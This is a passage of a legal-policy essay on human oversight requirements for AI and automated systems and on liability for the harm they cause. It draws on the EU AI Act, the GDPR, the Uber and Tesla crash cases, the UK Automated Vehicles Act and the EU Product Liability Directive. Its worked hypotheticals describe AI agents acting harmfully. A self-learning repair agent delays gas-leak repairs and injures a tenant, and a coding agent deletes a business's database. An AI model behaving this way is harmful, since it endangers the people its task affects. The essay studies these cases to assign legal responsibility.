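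Companies also lack detailed instructions for complying. Nannini and colleagues report that the European standards bodies were still drafting the standard on human oversight in early 2026, and that the Commission's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents. Authorities will have to choose how to test compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) compares checklists, which are cheap but may reveal little, with experiments on real supervisors, which cost far more. Using a checklist, an authority would record that the recruiter has an override button. In an experiment, it could plant 50 unjustified rejections in her queue and count how many she reverses.

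### Whether proportionate oversight can be intermittent

Article 14 requires oversight measures to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", and requires the supervisor to have its listed abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". These phrases appear to allow less than continuous supervision.

The rest of the article supports that reading. Article 14(5) covers systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. It forbids the deployer to act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for some policing and border uses. The legislators required a human check of every output only for this kind of system. For the others, they required that people be able to oversee the system while it is in use, which is compatible with looking at it only some of the time.

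In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems* gives an example of such oversight in which an AI system decides employees' pay rises and the supervisor checks only that the overall results stay within a set level of parity. The recruiter could likewise compare rejection rates for different age groups each week, which might reveal a bias that no single rejection shows.

There are limits to how loosely a company can interpret "proportionate". The supervisor must be able to override the output "in any particular situation", so she needs access to individual cases even if she seldom opens them. The reference to autonomy also makes it hard to argue that an agent needs less oversight because it was built to work alone. A weekly comparison would be useless for a system whose first mistake can kill someone. No court has ruled on any of this because the obligations do not apply yet.

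### Meaningful review under the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One example in the regulation's preamble is online recruitment without human intervention.

A company can't avoid Article 22 by having someone click "confirm". As the World Economic Forum article explains, regulators expect the reviewer to have the authority to overrule the decision and enough knowledge to weigh all the relevant data. The SCHUFA judgment on credit scores supports the same conclusion. If a recruiter confirms 400 rankings a day, that probably wouldn't count as meaningful human involvement.

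The weekly comparison that might satisfy Article 14 doesn't solve this problem, because nobody would consider applicants individually. The agency would have to rely on one of Article 22's exceptions, which cover decisions necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, it must let applicants obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

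This could make the recruiter's job manageable. If the system rejects 350 people a day and 2% of them ask for a review, she has seven cases a day and more than an hour for each. It would also suit people's strengths. Fink argues that people are poor at checking an algorithm's output for accuracy but can give those affected by a decision the hearing they are entitled to. But applicants over 50 can't tell from a single rejection that the system disfavours them, so few may ask for a review. The agency would therefore need the weekly comparison as well.

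### Green's criticism and the defence of the rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Chiodo and colleagues list his three categories: policies that restrict decisions made solely by machines, policies that emphasise human discretion, and policies that require meaningful human input. Green argues that people cannot do what the policies expect of them, so the policies make faulty or controversial algorithms seem acceptable without correcting them. When something goes wrong, the vendor and the agency that bought the algorithm can blame the person who was supposed to catch it.

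The evidence about attention and automation bias supports the first criticism. The second is harder to establish because it depends on what governments would have done without the policies. An agency that was not allowed to shift responsibility to a supervisor might have rejected a bad algorithm, or it might have used the algorithm with no supervisor. Chiodo and colleagues cite research suggesting that keeping a human in the loop increases AI uptake while possibly reducing accuracy. That fits Green's account, though greater uptake does not show that the systems were faulty.

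Fink says officials are set up for failure when they are formally accountable for decisions they lack the time or understanding to influence. Other legal writers call such a person a "liability sponge", because their main function is to absorb legal responsibility. Fink would keep the role, but she wants its purpose defined beforehand and matched to tasks people can perform. She also warns against relaxing other safeguards because a human is present.

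*Better together*, an article on fairness under the AI Act, sets out the aims of human oversight. A person can correct errors and bias, be accountable where an AI system has no legal liability, and respond with empathy to individual circumstances. The article finds that the Act only partially puts these aims into practice.

Error correction is a good reason to have a human supervisor where people can recognise the errors, as a pharmacist might recognise an impossible dose, and empathy is a good reason where they have time to listen. Accountability alone is a much weaker reason. Naming an employee with less power as supervisor adds someone to blame without adding control over the system, and the company already has managers to hold accountable, since they chose the system and decided how to use it.

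Defenders can fairly reply that bad implementation is no reason to drop the requirement. Without it, a rejected applicant might find nobody able to reverse an obvious mistake, and the recruiter would have no legal basis for demanding training or a smaller workload. Green's proposal keeps part of the requirement. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using one at all, show evidence that any planned human oversight works, and submit both the justification and the evidence to public review. That moves the burden of proof from the supervisor to the institution that appoints her. The World Economic Forum article also calls for proof that supervisors can override the system, since their presence alone is little evidence that they can.

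### The moral crumple zone and experiments on blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the blame can fall on the nearest human operator, who had only limited control. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator instead absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots, who suddenly had to fly by hand, stalled the aircraft. They made serious mistakes, but the automation had also left them with little practice in manual flying at high altitude.

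Experiments partly support her account. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad et al., 2020) describes studies in which people judged invented crashes. In each crash, two drivers, either of which could be a human or a machine, shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. If only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was human or machine. If a human and a machine both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less. The researchers warned that juries might therefore be too lenient towards the makers of faulty systems.

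In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* (2022), Beckers and colleagues found that participants held the driver primarily responsible for a crash even though they recognised that the automation had made the driver less able to prevent it.

Other results point in the opposite direction. *Blame Attribution Asymmetry in Human–Automation Cooperation* (Liu and Du, 2022) used four experiments with 1,045 participants to compare equivalent crashes caused by either a human or the automation in a partly automated car. Participants judged the automation's crash more harshly, blamed the automation and its creators more, and thought the victim should receive more compensation.

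These findings can both be right if people blame a machine less when a human also made a mistake, but not when the machine fails alone. A supervisor who does not intervene nearly always appears to have made a mistake, so the machine would get less blame in most failures of supervised systems. But the participants were reacting to short descriptions, while a jury hears weeks of evidence about what the company knew.

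### The Tempe crash

In March 2018, Uber's self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car gave its safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, only 0.2 seconds' warning, but her job was to watch the road whether or not it warned her. According to Fortune (2019), she was watching a video instead. She told police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere".

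Uber had made this kind of lapse more likely and more dangerous. Less than five months before the crash, it had cut the number of safety drivers in each car from two to one, while General Motors' Cruise still used two. Uber's self-driving unit had no separate safety division and no formal safety plan. Uber's modified Volvo came with automatic emergency braking and a driver-alertness monitor, but both were disabled whenever Uber's computer was driving. Uber later told investigators that its revised software would have recognised Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the moment of impact.

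The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, attributed the crash to both the driver and Uber. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gave the probable cause as the driver's failure to monitor the road because her phone distracted her. It listed Uber's poor assessment of safety risks, weak oversight of its drivers and failure to deal with their growing complacency as contributing causes. It also mentioned that Herzberg was impaired and crossing outside a crosswalk, and that Arizona supervised testing of such cars inadequately.

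Prosecutors announced in 2019 that they had found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. They charged Vasquez, the backup driver, with negligent homicide, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Vasquez fits Elish's description only in part. She neglected the one task she had, and it seems reasonable to hold her responsible for that. But the company chose to rely on one person's attention with few other safeguards, and no one else there was convicted. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury considered how much the monotony of the job should reduce her blame.

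### Benavides v. Tesla

After a crash in Florida a year later, a jury divided the fault. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers and controls the speed, but the driver has to supervise it constantly. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to find it. His car went through a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

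McGee had also been driving badly before he dropped the phone. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* recounts that the speed limit was 45, he was holding the accelerator down, and the instructions told drivers not to use Autopilot on that kind of road. The car gave audible warnings when he stopped paying attention. If he ignored them, it recorded a "strikeout" and disabled Autopilot, but he could restore it by shifting into park and back into drive. He got 23 strikeouts in three months, including one on the day of the crash.

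This record counts against McGee, but it also helped the victims' case against Tesla. Their lawyers argued that the design was defective because drivers could use Autopilot on roads it could not handle and it did too little to keep them attentive. The car had detected 23 times that McGee was not supervising it and had let him continue each time. One of their experts thought a longer suspension after a strikeout would have prevented the crash. The lawyers also argued that Tesla had misled drivers about what Autopilot could do. Axios' *Tesla Autopilot verdict sends a chill across the industry* (2025) reports that McGee said in court, "I trusted the technology too much."

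Tesla told viewers in a 2016 commercial that "the person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons", which clearly describes a nominal supervisor. Marquette Law School notes that the footage later turned out to be staged.

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It put Angulo's losses at $70 million, so Tesla's share was $23.1 million. Tesla also owed $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate and $200 million in punitive damages, for a total of about $243 million. McGee had already settled with the victims, so he was not a defendant.

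McGee might have recovered nothing if he had been the one injured. According to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), most states' rules on shared fault would bar a driver who was 67% to blame from recovering any damages. Most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the drivers. In their cases, the failure to supervise can cancel the manufacturer's liability for a defect that made the failure more likely.

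Tesla (2025) argued in its motion to overturn the verdict that McGee alone caused the crash. It said that no car on sale in 2019 would have stopped while the driver was pressing the accelerator, and cited McGee's admission that he would not have crashed if he had been paying attention. Tesla also pointed out that he had not read its warnings, and that any safety feature may embolden a few reckless drivers while protecting many others. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) adds that the missing features had drawbacks. For example, a car that brakes for objects outside its lane may also brake for things that are not there, and the car behind may hit it.

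Tesla's argument about braking is strong, since the victims' experts did not identify a car that would have stopped. Its argument about attention is less convincing, because the car already counted strikeouts and Tesla could have locked Autopilot after repeated ones without new technology. It is much less certain that a longer lockout would have changed McGee's behaviour that evening, and Tesla criticised the idea as speculation.

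The trial judge, Beth Bloom, upheld the verdict in February 2026 and said the evidence "more than supported" it (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla has appealed to the federal Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. The victims' side asked the court in September to leave the award in place (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026). The appeal is still pending, so the court may overturn the division of fault.

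Neither crash depended on software that learned after release, but both show how courts and prosecutors treat a person who fails to watch a machine. That person's task would have been harder if the software had kept learning.

### A law that frees the person in the seat

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is based on the opposite assumption, that a person should not have to watch a car that drives itself. The Act follows a 2022 report in which the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission noted that people find it harder to monitor a task passively than to take part in it.

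The Act defines a vehicle as travelling autonomously only if its equipment is in control and no individual is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. A car that needs someone to monitor it therefore cannot qualify, and its driver keeps the usual responsibility. The Act would not protect McGee, because Autopilot required him to supervise it.

If the government authorises a self-driving feature that qualifies, the person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge" while the feature is on. Prosecutors cannot then charge that person with an offence arising from how the car drives, such as speeding or running a red light. The user-in-charge remains responsible for other things, including insurance and children's seat belts.

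The car may prompt the user-in-charge to take over, but to be authorised it must give them enough time to do so and cope safely if they don't respond. The 0.2 seconds Vasquez had would plainly not be enough. Once the time allowed has passed, the user-in-charge loses immunity.

Responsibility for the driving moves to a company, the "authorised self-driving entity", which must ensure the vehicle continues to meet the standard for authorisation. The government can fine the company or suspend the authorisation. In 2025 the government aimed to have the whole scheme working in the second half of 2027, so there are no convictions or acquittals yet to show how the immunity works in practice.

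Parliament could exempt the person in the seat because driving is an unusually well-defined task. Traffic law already exists, and the Act's safety principles must aim for cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Engineers can compare collisions per mile. A regulator can approve a feature for motorways only, and a car that gets into difficulty can often stop. Without these conditions, the exemption would remove a protection for passengers and pedestrians without replacing it.

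The scheme could cover self-learning software if a company collected data from its cars, trained a new version centrally and tested that version before release. The duty to keep meeting the standard already fits that process, which resembles the approval of updates to medical devices. The duty fits badly if each car learns separately from its own journeys, because the company would be answerable for thousands of versions it had never tested, and the cars would no longer match the one the government had authorised. The government could require each car to keep its learning within tested limits, for example by adapting its choice of route but never its braking distance.

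Extending the immunity beyond driving would be harder. A regulator could test whether a recruitment system disadvantages older applicants, but it has no accepted measure of how well a careful and competent recruiter chooses. A general-purpose agent may book flights and edit databases, so nobody could authorise it for a defined task unless its deployer first restricted it to one. Until a legislature sets such a standard and finds a company willing to take responsibility for meeting it, the recruiter's best protection is a written record of her workload and of any warnings she gave her employer.

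## Who pays for the harm

A record of the recruiter's workload may protect her, but it does not compensate the applicants her employer's system rejected. To get compensation, a victim usually has to find a defendant who was careless, made a defective product, or is legally responsible for what someone else did. *From liability gaps to liability overlaps* (Custers, Lahmann and Scott, 2025) uses "liability gap" for any case in which existing rules lead to a morally unsatisfactory result. This includes cases where the law holds the wrong person liable, and cases where several liable parties all escape by blaming one another.

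The housing example shows how each route works. The repair agent had learned from its notes to book dangerous gas faults as routine visits, and a tenant suffered carbon monoxide poisoning while she waited nine days for an engineer. Suppose her losses come to $2 million.

### Negligence and the length of a duty

A person who sues for negligence has to prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused harm of a foreseeable kind. Duty is the easiest of these for the tenant to prove against the housing company, because a landlord plainly has to take care over gas appliances. It is harder to prove against the model's developer, which has no dealings with her and did not know anyone would use its model for boilers.

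Learning after release makes it less clear how long a duty lasts. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, proposes that developers and deployers have a continuing duty to monitor AI systems and report failures, and that developers also have a duty to correct faults they learn about. Htin argues that the law can expect quick corrections because updating software costs far less than recalling cars. This argument holds for a fault in the software that every customer receives. But the housing agent's fault was in notes written by a single customer's copy, and the software firm could correct them only if it had access to them.

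Custers and colleagues distinguish diagnosing a risk from responding to it, and suggest that a party unable to fix a problem may still have a duty to report it. The heating contractor could not change the housing agent's memory, but it could have told the housing company that its own agent kept refusing urgent bookings.

### The Hand formula: review or tighter limits

To decide whether a defendant breached its duty, American courts often use a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York Harbor and sunk while the employee who should have been aboard was away. The court had to decide whether the owner should have kept someone on the barge. Hand wrote that a precaution is owed if its burden B is less than the probability P of the harm multiplied by the loss L:

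B < P × L

For a precaution that only reduces the risk, the right-hand side is the expected loss it prevents. Suppose the repair agent handles 20,000 requests a year and, without precautions, there is a 5% chance each year that a delayed gas repair will cause a $2 million injury. The expected loss is then $100,000 a year. The company could pay a person $60 an hour to review each booking for two minutes, which would cost $40,000 a year and catch 45% of the dangerous delays. Or it could add a fixed rule that sends an engineer the same day whenever a request mentions gas, a boiler or symptoms of poisoning. The extra visits would cost $15,000 a year, and the rule would catch 90% of the dangerous delays. If the two precautions miss cases independently, the costs are as follows.

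| Precautions | Yearly cost | Expected loss remaining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Human review | $40,000 | $55,000 | $95,000 |
| Fixed rule | $15,000 | $10,000 | $25,000 |
| Both | $55,000 | $5,500 | $60,500 |

Either precaution passes Hand's test if the company has nothing else in place. A company that already has the rule does not owe its tenants review as well, because review would cost $40,000 and prevent only $4,500 of expected loss. But a company that relies on review alone is negligent despite having a person in the loop, because spending $15,000 on the rule would prevent another $49,500 of expected loss.

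P, the yearly chance of an injury, is hard to estimate for a self-learning system. The company's 5% may come from a trial that ended before the agent had written any notes. This uncertainty matters much more for review, which is worth its cost only if P exceeds about 4.4%, than for the rule, which is worth its cost if P exceeds 0.8%. A company that doesn't know what its agent has learned therefore still has good reason to adopt the rule.

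Htin thinks the formula can fail altogether. If a hospital uses AI to find tumours that doctors cannot see, he argues, the burden of checking its output approaches infinity and the calculation becomes void. But if checking the output is impossible, the court only has to leave that precaution out of the comparison. It can still ask whether the hospital should have confirmed the results with a biopsy, tested the system on its own patients first, or restricted what it used the system for.

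### Whether a token reviewer is negligent in itself

Htin argues that a deployer should be considered negligent if it assigns a person to oversee an AI system without designing the role around human abilities, especially in high-risk uses. He calls for training on how the system fails and for measures that deliberately slow the person down, such as requiring a judge to enter her reasoning before she sees a risk score. He says that if a deployer skips these measures to save money and serious harm follows, the breach will be "mathematically evident". But it would be evident only if the measures would have reduced the risk enough to justify their cost, and there is little evidence of how well most of them work over months.

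In some cases, a court could still hold a token reviewer against the deployer. In many American states, breaking a safety statute counts as negligence if the statute was meant to prevent the kind of harm that resulted. Once the EU AI Act's duties on deployers apply, giving a recruiter 72 seconds per application could be evidence of a breach, but national law would determine whether a rejected applicant could use that breach to claim damages.

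A token reviewer can also do harm if others rely on her. The heating contractor might stop questioning odd bookings because it believes somebody at the housing company has checked them. If no statute applies and nobody relies on her, a useless reviewer leaves the tenant no worse off than no reviewer would, and the company's negligence lies in the missing rule.

Naming a reviewer can even help the tenant's case. An employer has to pay for harm caused by an employee's carelessness at work, so if the reviewer carelessly passed a request that mentioned a yellow flame and headaches, the tenant can sue the company without proving anything about the software. The claim fails if the reviewer had so little time that even a careful person would have missed the problem.

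### Foreseeability and causation

The housing company may argue that nobody could have foreseen that its agent would learn from refusals over missing fault codes to treat gas leaks as routine. Courts generally ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact sequence of events, and an injury from a late gas repair is an obvious danger of letting software schedule repairs. The company's argument also weakens as complaints about slow boiler repairs come in.

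Htin proposes a central database of AI failures, so that a developer could no longer call a risk unforeseeable once it had appeared there often enough. It would be most useful for faults that many systems share. Landlords who read that another landlord's agent had misfiled gas leaks would know what kind of fault to look for, but not whether their own agents had it.

Causation can defeat a claim even when the breach is clear. In most civil cases, the tenant must show that she would probably have escaped injury if the company had taken proper care. Suppose the company had neither the rule nor the reviewer, and she complains only that nobody reviewed her booking. The company owed her a review, because reviewing costs $40,000 and prevents $45,000 of expected loss. But the reviewer would have caught only 45% of dangerous delays, so the reviewer would probably have missed this one, and the claim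 fails. Some courts compensate people for a lost chance, though mostly in medical cases. The tenant would have a much stronger claim if she complained about the missing rule, which would have worked nine times in ten.

The same difficulty arises if she says the company should not have let the agent learn unchecked. Suppose the agent delays a share p₁ of dangerous repairs with its notes and p₀ without them. If the notes never prevent a delay, the chance that they caused any particular one is

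(p₁ − p₀) / p₁

If p₁ is 12% and p₀ is 4%, the notes caused two thirds of the delays, which is enough for a tenant to win. If p₀ is 7%, the share falls to 42%, and every tenant with such a claim loses, including those whose delays the notes caused. Rerunning the tenant's own request without the notes would be better evidence than these averages, but it requires a copy of the agent's memory from the day of the request.

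### The EU's new rules on defective products

Under product liability law, a claimant does not have to prove that anyone was careless. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), or Directive 2024/2853, replaces rules from 1985 and covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, whether installed or used over the internet, and the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. It excludes free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product can be liable for the software's defects.

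Under the Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts judging this must consider how any ability to keep learning after release affects the product. The preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". The manufacturer doesn't have to foresee the behaviour to be liable for it. This answers Matthias, who thought manufacturers escaped responsibility because they could not predict what their machines would learn.

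A manufacturer also cannot easily shift the loss to the person watching the machine. The preamble says that warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and it counts a machine user's lapses in concentration as foreseeable use. Only the victim's own fault can reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim, so a manufacturer could not reduce a bystander's claim by blaming an inattentive driver, the way Tesla did in the Benavides case.

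Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the product went on sale. Because a self-learning system keeps changing after sale, this defence could have let its manufacturer escape liability altogether. The Directive therefore removes the defence for defects caused by software within the manufacturer's control, which lasts for as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. The firm that sold the housing agent could still update it, so the firm could not defend itself by arguing that the agent was safe when it was sold.

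The Directive also treats a system as a new product if learning substantially modifies it. The modified version counts as entering the market at the time of the modification, which restarts the ten-year period for bringing claims. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* notes that a substantial modification after December 2026 may bring an older product under the new rules. Where no product safety law sets a threshold, a modification is substantial only if the manufacturer did not foresee it in the first risk assessment and it makes the product more dangerous or creates a different hazard.

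According to Computer Weekly's *Produkthaftung und KI*, a customer that trains an AI system on its own data could be modifying it enough to be liable as its manufacturer too. It is less clear whether the housing company did this by giving the agent high ratings for quick bookings. The software firm designed the agent to learn from such ratings, so it presumably consented to the change, and a change the manufacturer consents to remains within its control.

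### How the Directive eases proof

The tenant still has to prove her injury, a defect and the link between them, but the Directive makes this easier. If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the software firm to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, even if the firm has to compile new documents to do so. If the firm refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product failed to meet a safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use.

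If the firm hands over everything and the claimant's experts still cannot explain the agent's behaviour, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided that proving them would be excessively difficult and the claimant shows that they are likely. Technical complexity is not enough by itself, although Htin describes the rule as if it were. The claimant does not have to explain how the AI works, and the firm can try to rebut the presumption.

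The firm can disclose only the records it has. Under the preamble, missing logs are a breach that triggers the presumption of a defect only if the law requires the product to keep them. The AI Act requires logging for high-risk systems, and an agent that books repairs may well not be one. If the developer never kept old versions of the agent's memory, the tenant may have to rely on the booking itself as evidence of a defect. That might be enough, because a nine-day wait despite a yellow flame and headaches looks like an obvious malfunction.

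### Defects nobody could have discovered

A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, even with the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge accessible at the time. What its own engineers knew does not matter. This defence is the closest thing in the Directive to Matthias's argument. Whether it succeeds for a self-learning system depends on how the court describes the defect.

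Whether anyone could have found the defect before release depends on how it is described. If it is the housing agent's note about fault codes, nobody could have, because the note did not exist yet. But if it is a memory that can learn dangerous habits with nothing to stop it, researchers had described the problem in 2025, when Shao and colleagues found that agents became less safe as they stored experience. This broader description fits the preamble better. The defence also refers to the period in which the manufacturer keeps control, which suggests that a firm that can still update the agent must keep up with new research. Even if the defect is only the note, a firm that could read the agent's memory could have found it once the agent had written it.

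Member states may remove this defence for specific types of product if they can justify doing so in the public interest. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) reports that Hungary has limited the defence for pharmaceuticals.

### Transposition by the member states

A directive needs national legislation to take full effect. In an article published in early November 2026, Eversheds Sutherland found that only Hungary and Croatia had finished passing theirs, 12 other member states had started and 13 had made no significant progress. That count seems to predate Germany's new act. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) reports that Germany published the act on 27 October and that it will let courts order disclosure from third parties, such as a software supplier that is not being sued. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported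 on 4 December, five days before the deadline, that Ireland had not yet published a draft, although its government had said it would be on time.

If a country is late putting the Directive into national law, a victim there generally cannot enforce it directly against a private company. Judges must interpret existing national law in line with the Directive as far as they can without contradicting the plain meaning of a statute. National versions also differ in ways that could decide a case. Finland and Sweden, for example, have dropped the word "excessive" from the test for presuming a defect, which makes the presumption easier to obtain.

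The United Kingdom is further behind. Its Law Commission proposed in October 2026 that software and AI systems count as products, and Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) expects a final report in late 2027. Northern Ireland must apply the EU rules under a separate agreement.

### Harms the Directive leaves out

Only people, not companies, can claim under the Directive, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data. It excludes data used for professional purposes, so a business whose coding agent deleted its customer database would get nothing. It also does not cover discrimination, breaches of privacy or purely financial losses, although people may have claims for these under other laws. The executive stranded by Matthias's lift would have no claim under the Directive because the loss was purely financial.

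In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law for some of these cases, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault-based claims easier to prove. According to Silicon Republic's *EU withdraws its AI Liability Directive* (2025), it would have simplified legal action for people discriminated against by AI during recruitment. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it expected to drop the proposal because there was "no foreseeable agreement" among the member states, as quoted in Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025). It published the formal withdrawal on 6 October 2025, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025).

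The applicants over 50 in the recruitment example therefore depend mainly on national law. The tenant would too if she sued the housing company for running the agent carelessly, because the product rules cover manufacturers and sellers but not a company that only uses the product. Micallef Grimaud (2026) writes in *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* that, under Malta's traditional laws, it takes complex analysis of each case to prove that an AI malfunctioned and who should answer for it. Everyone kept their existing right to compensation when the proposal was withdrawn. The applicants can still sue under anti-discrimination law, but without the help with evidence that the proposal would have given them.

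### Answering for what software does

Parents, animal owners and employers sometimes have to pay for harm they did not personally cause, and companies should arguably do the same when their AI systems cause harm. The best-known decision is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers, and it wrongly told him he could apply after travelling. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, held that the airline had failed to take reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages.

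The decision does not bind other courts, and nothing suggests that the chatbot had learned its error from customers. The tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website rather than as an employee, and found the airline itself negligent.

American law is similar. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) explains that the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of US agency law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, not as a legal agent. A company's software can also bind the company to a contract that no human read. The law firm concludes that whoever uses a tool is responsible for what it does. This is too broad for negligence, because a driver whose well-maintained brakes suddenly fail is using a tool but has not been careless.

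Treating the software as an employee would help the tenant more. But an employer is normally liable only if its employee did something wrong, and software cannot breach a duty of care. A legislature or court could solve this problem by asking whether a human who made the same decision would have been negligent. A human dispatcher who scheduled the tenant's call nine days away would plainly have been negligent, so the housing company would have to pay, regardless of what the agent had learned or how. This test works less well for decisions that no human makes, such as adjusting 16 lifts at once.

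Recent American rulings have let claims proceed without deciding them. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California allowed a job applicant to argue that the vendor of an AI hiring tool, not the tool itself, was the employer's agent and therefore liable for discrimination. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a Florida court let product liability claims over a chatbot go forward. Dickinson Wright also describes two lawsuits against OpenAI over its products, one by a non-profit that says the company cannot escape the consequences of its agents' break-ins by claiming that "an AI did it". Neither suit has produced a ruling on that question. The AI Agent Accountability Act, a US Senate bill, would add new civil liability.

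### California's bar on blaming the machine

Under California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system alleged to have caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

The statute does not make anyone liable. The tenant would still have to prove duty, breach, causation and damage, or a defect if she sued over the product. The defendant may still present evidence about causation and foreseeability and argue that someone else was at fault.

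Under AB 316, the housing company could not tell a California jury that it owes nothing because the agent acted on its own. But it could say that no reasonable landlord would have foreseen what the agent learned, which for a self-learning system is nearly the same argument. The law does make a difference when a careless defendant wants to treat the machine's decision as the real cause. For example, if the company had failed to add the rule about gas faults, it could not say that the agent's choice broke the link between that failure and the injury.

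### Contract terms and insurers

After the tenant has won, the companies still have to settle among themselves who bears the loss. One large AI provider's updated commercial terms make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes, according to Dickinson Wright, which does not name the provider. The tenant never agreed to these terms, so they do not affect her claim. Suppose the housing company pays her $2 million, and its contract limits the software firm's liability to a year's fees of $30,000. The housing company then bears $1.97 million of the loss, even though the software firm designed the memory and was better placed to make it safe.

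The European Parliament and Council allow companies to divide a loss by contract, but no contract can reduce what a manufacturer owes an injured person. If several manufacturers are liable for the same damage, she can claim the whole amount from any one of them without having to work out how much each contributed. The manufacturer that pays can then pursue the others under national law, unless the defective component came from a small software company and the two agreed in advance to waive that right.

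Insurance could pay the housing company's share and make the company more careful. Htin argues that insurers in effect apply Hand's formula through their premiums, because a company will adopt a safety measure that costs less than its premium. Strictly, the measure must cost less than the resulting reduction in the premium. If the insurer offers a discount of more than $15,000 for the fixed rule, the housing company will adopt it. Insurers also see claims from many companies, so they may recognise a pattern that no single company would notice.

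Self-learning systems are hard to insure because past claims are less useful for predicting future ones once a system has changed. Systems that share a model can also all fail together. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in a year. It expects to pay $10 million. If the failures are independent, it will almost never pay more than $20 million. If one bad update would make every system fail, it still expects to pay $10 million on average, but it has a 1% chance of paying $1 billion.

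Some insurers have responded by limiting what they cover. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. In Germany, AssCompact's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026) warned insurance brokers that the new product liability act could leave gaps in businesses' existing cover.

### Strict liability, compulsory insurance and legal personality

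Lawmakers could go further than the Directive and make deployers strictly liable as well. In the table of precautions, the rule alone has the lowest total cost, so the housing company does best to adopt it under either negligence or strict liability. Under negligence, the company then owes nothing for the injuries that still occur, and tenants bear the remaining $10,000 of expected loss a year. Strict liability would shift that loss to the company.

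Strict liability also affects whether the company uses the agent at all. Suppose the agent saves $20,000 a year compared with human dispatchers who cause no such injuries. Under negligence, the company spends $15,000 on the rule and still saves $5,000, so it uses the agent even though the agent costs society more than it saves. Under strict liability, the company pays the full $25,000, so it keeps the dispatchers.

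Htin objects that strict liability acts as a tax on innovation, could stifle open-source development, and is poorly suited to changing systems because it tests for a defect only once. The Directive largely avoids the last two problems, since it exempts non-commercial open-source software and keeps manufacturers liable for defects that appear later. The effect on innovation is a more serious worry, because a company that pays for all the harm its system causes but keeps only part of the benefit may abandon a system that would have done more good than harm. The Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026) reports that German business representatives also warned at a parliamentary hearing that the new act could make products more expensive and endanger the country as a place to do business.

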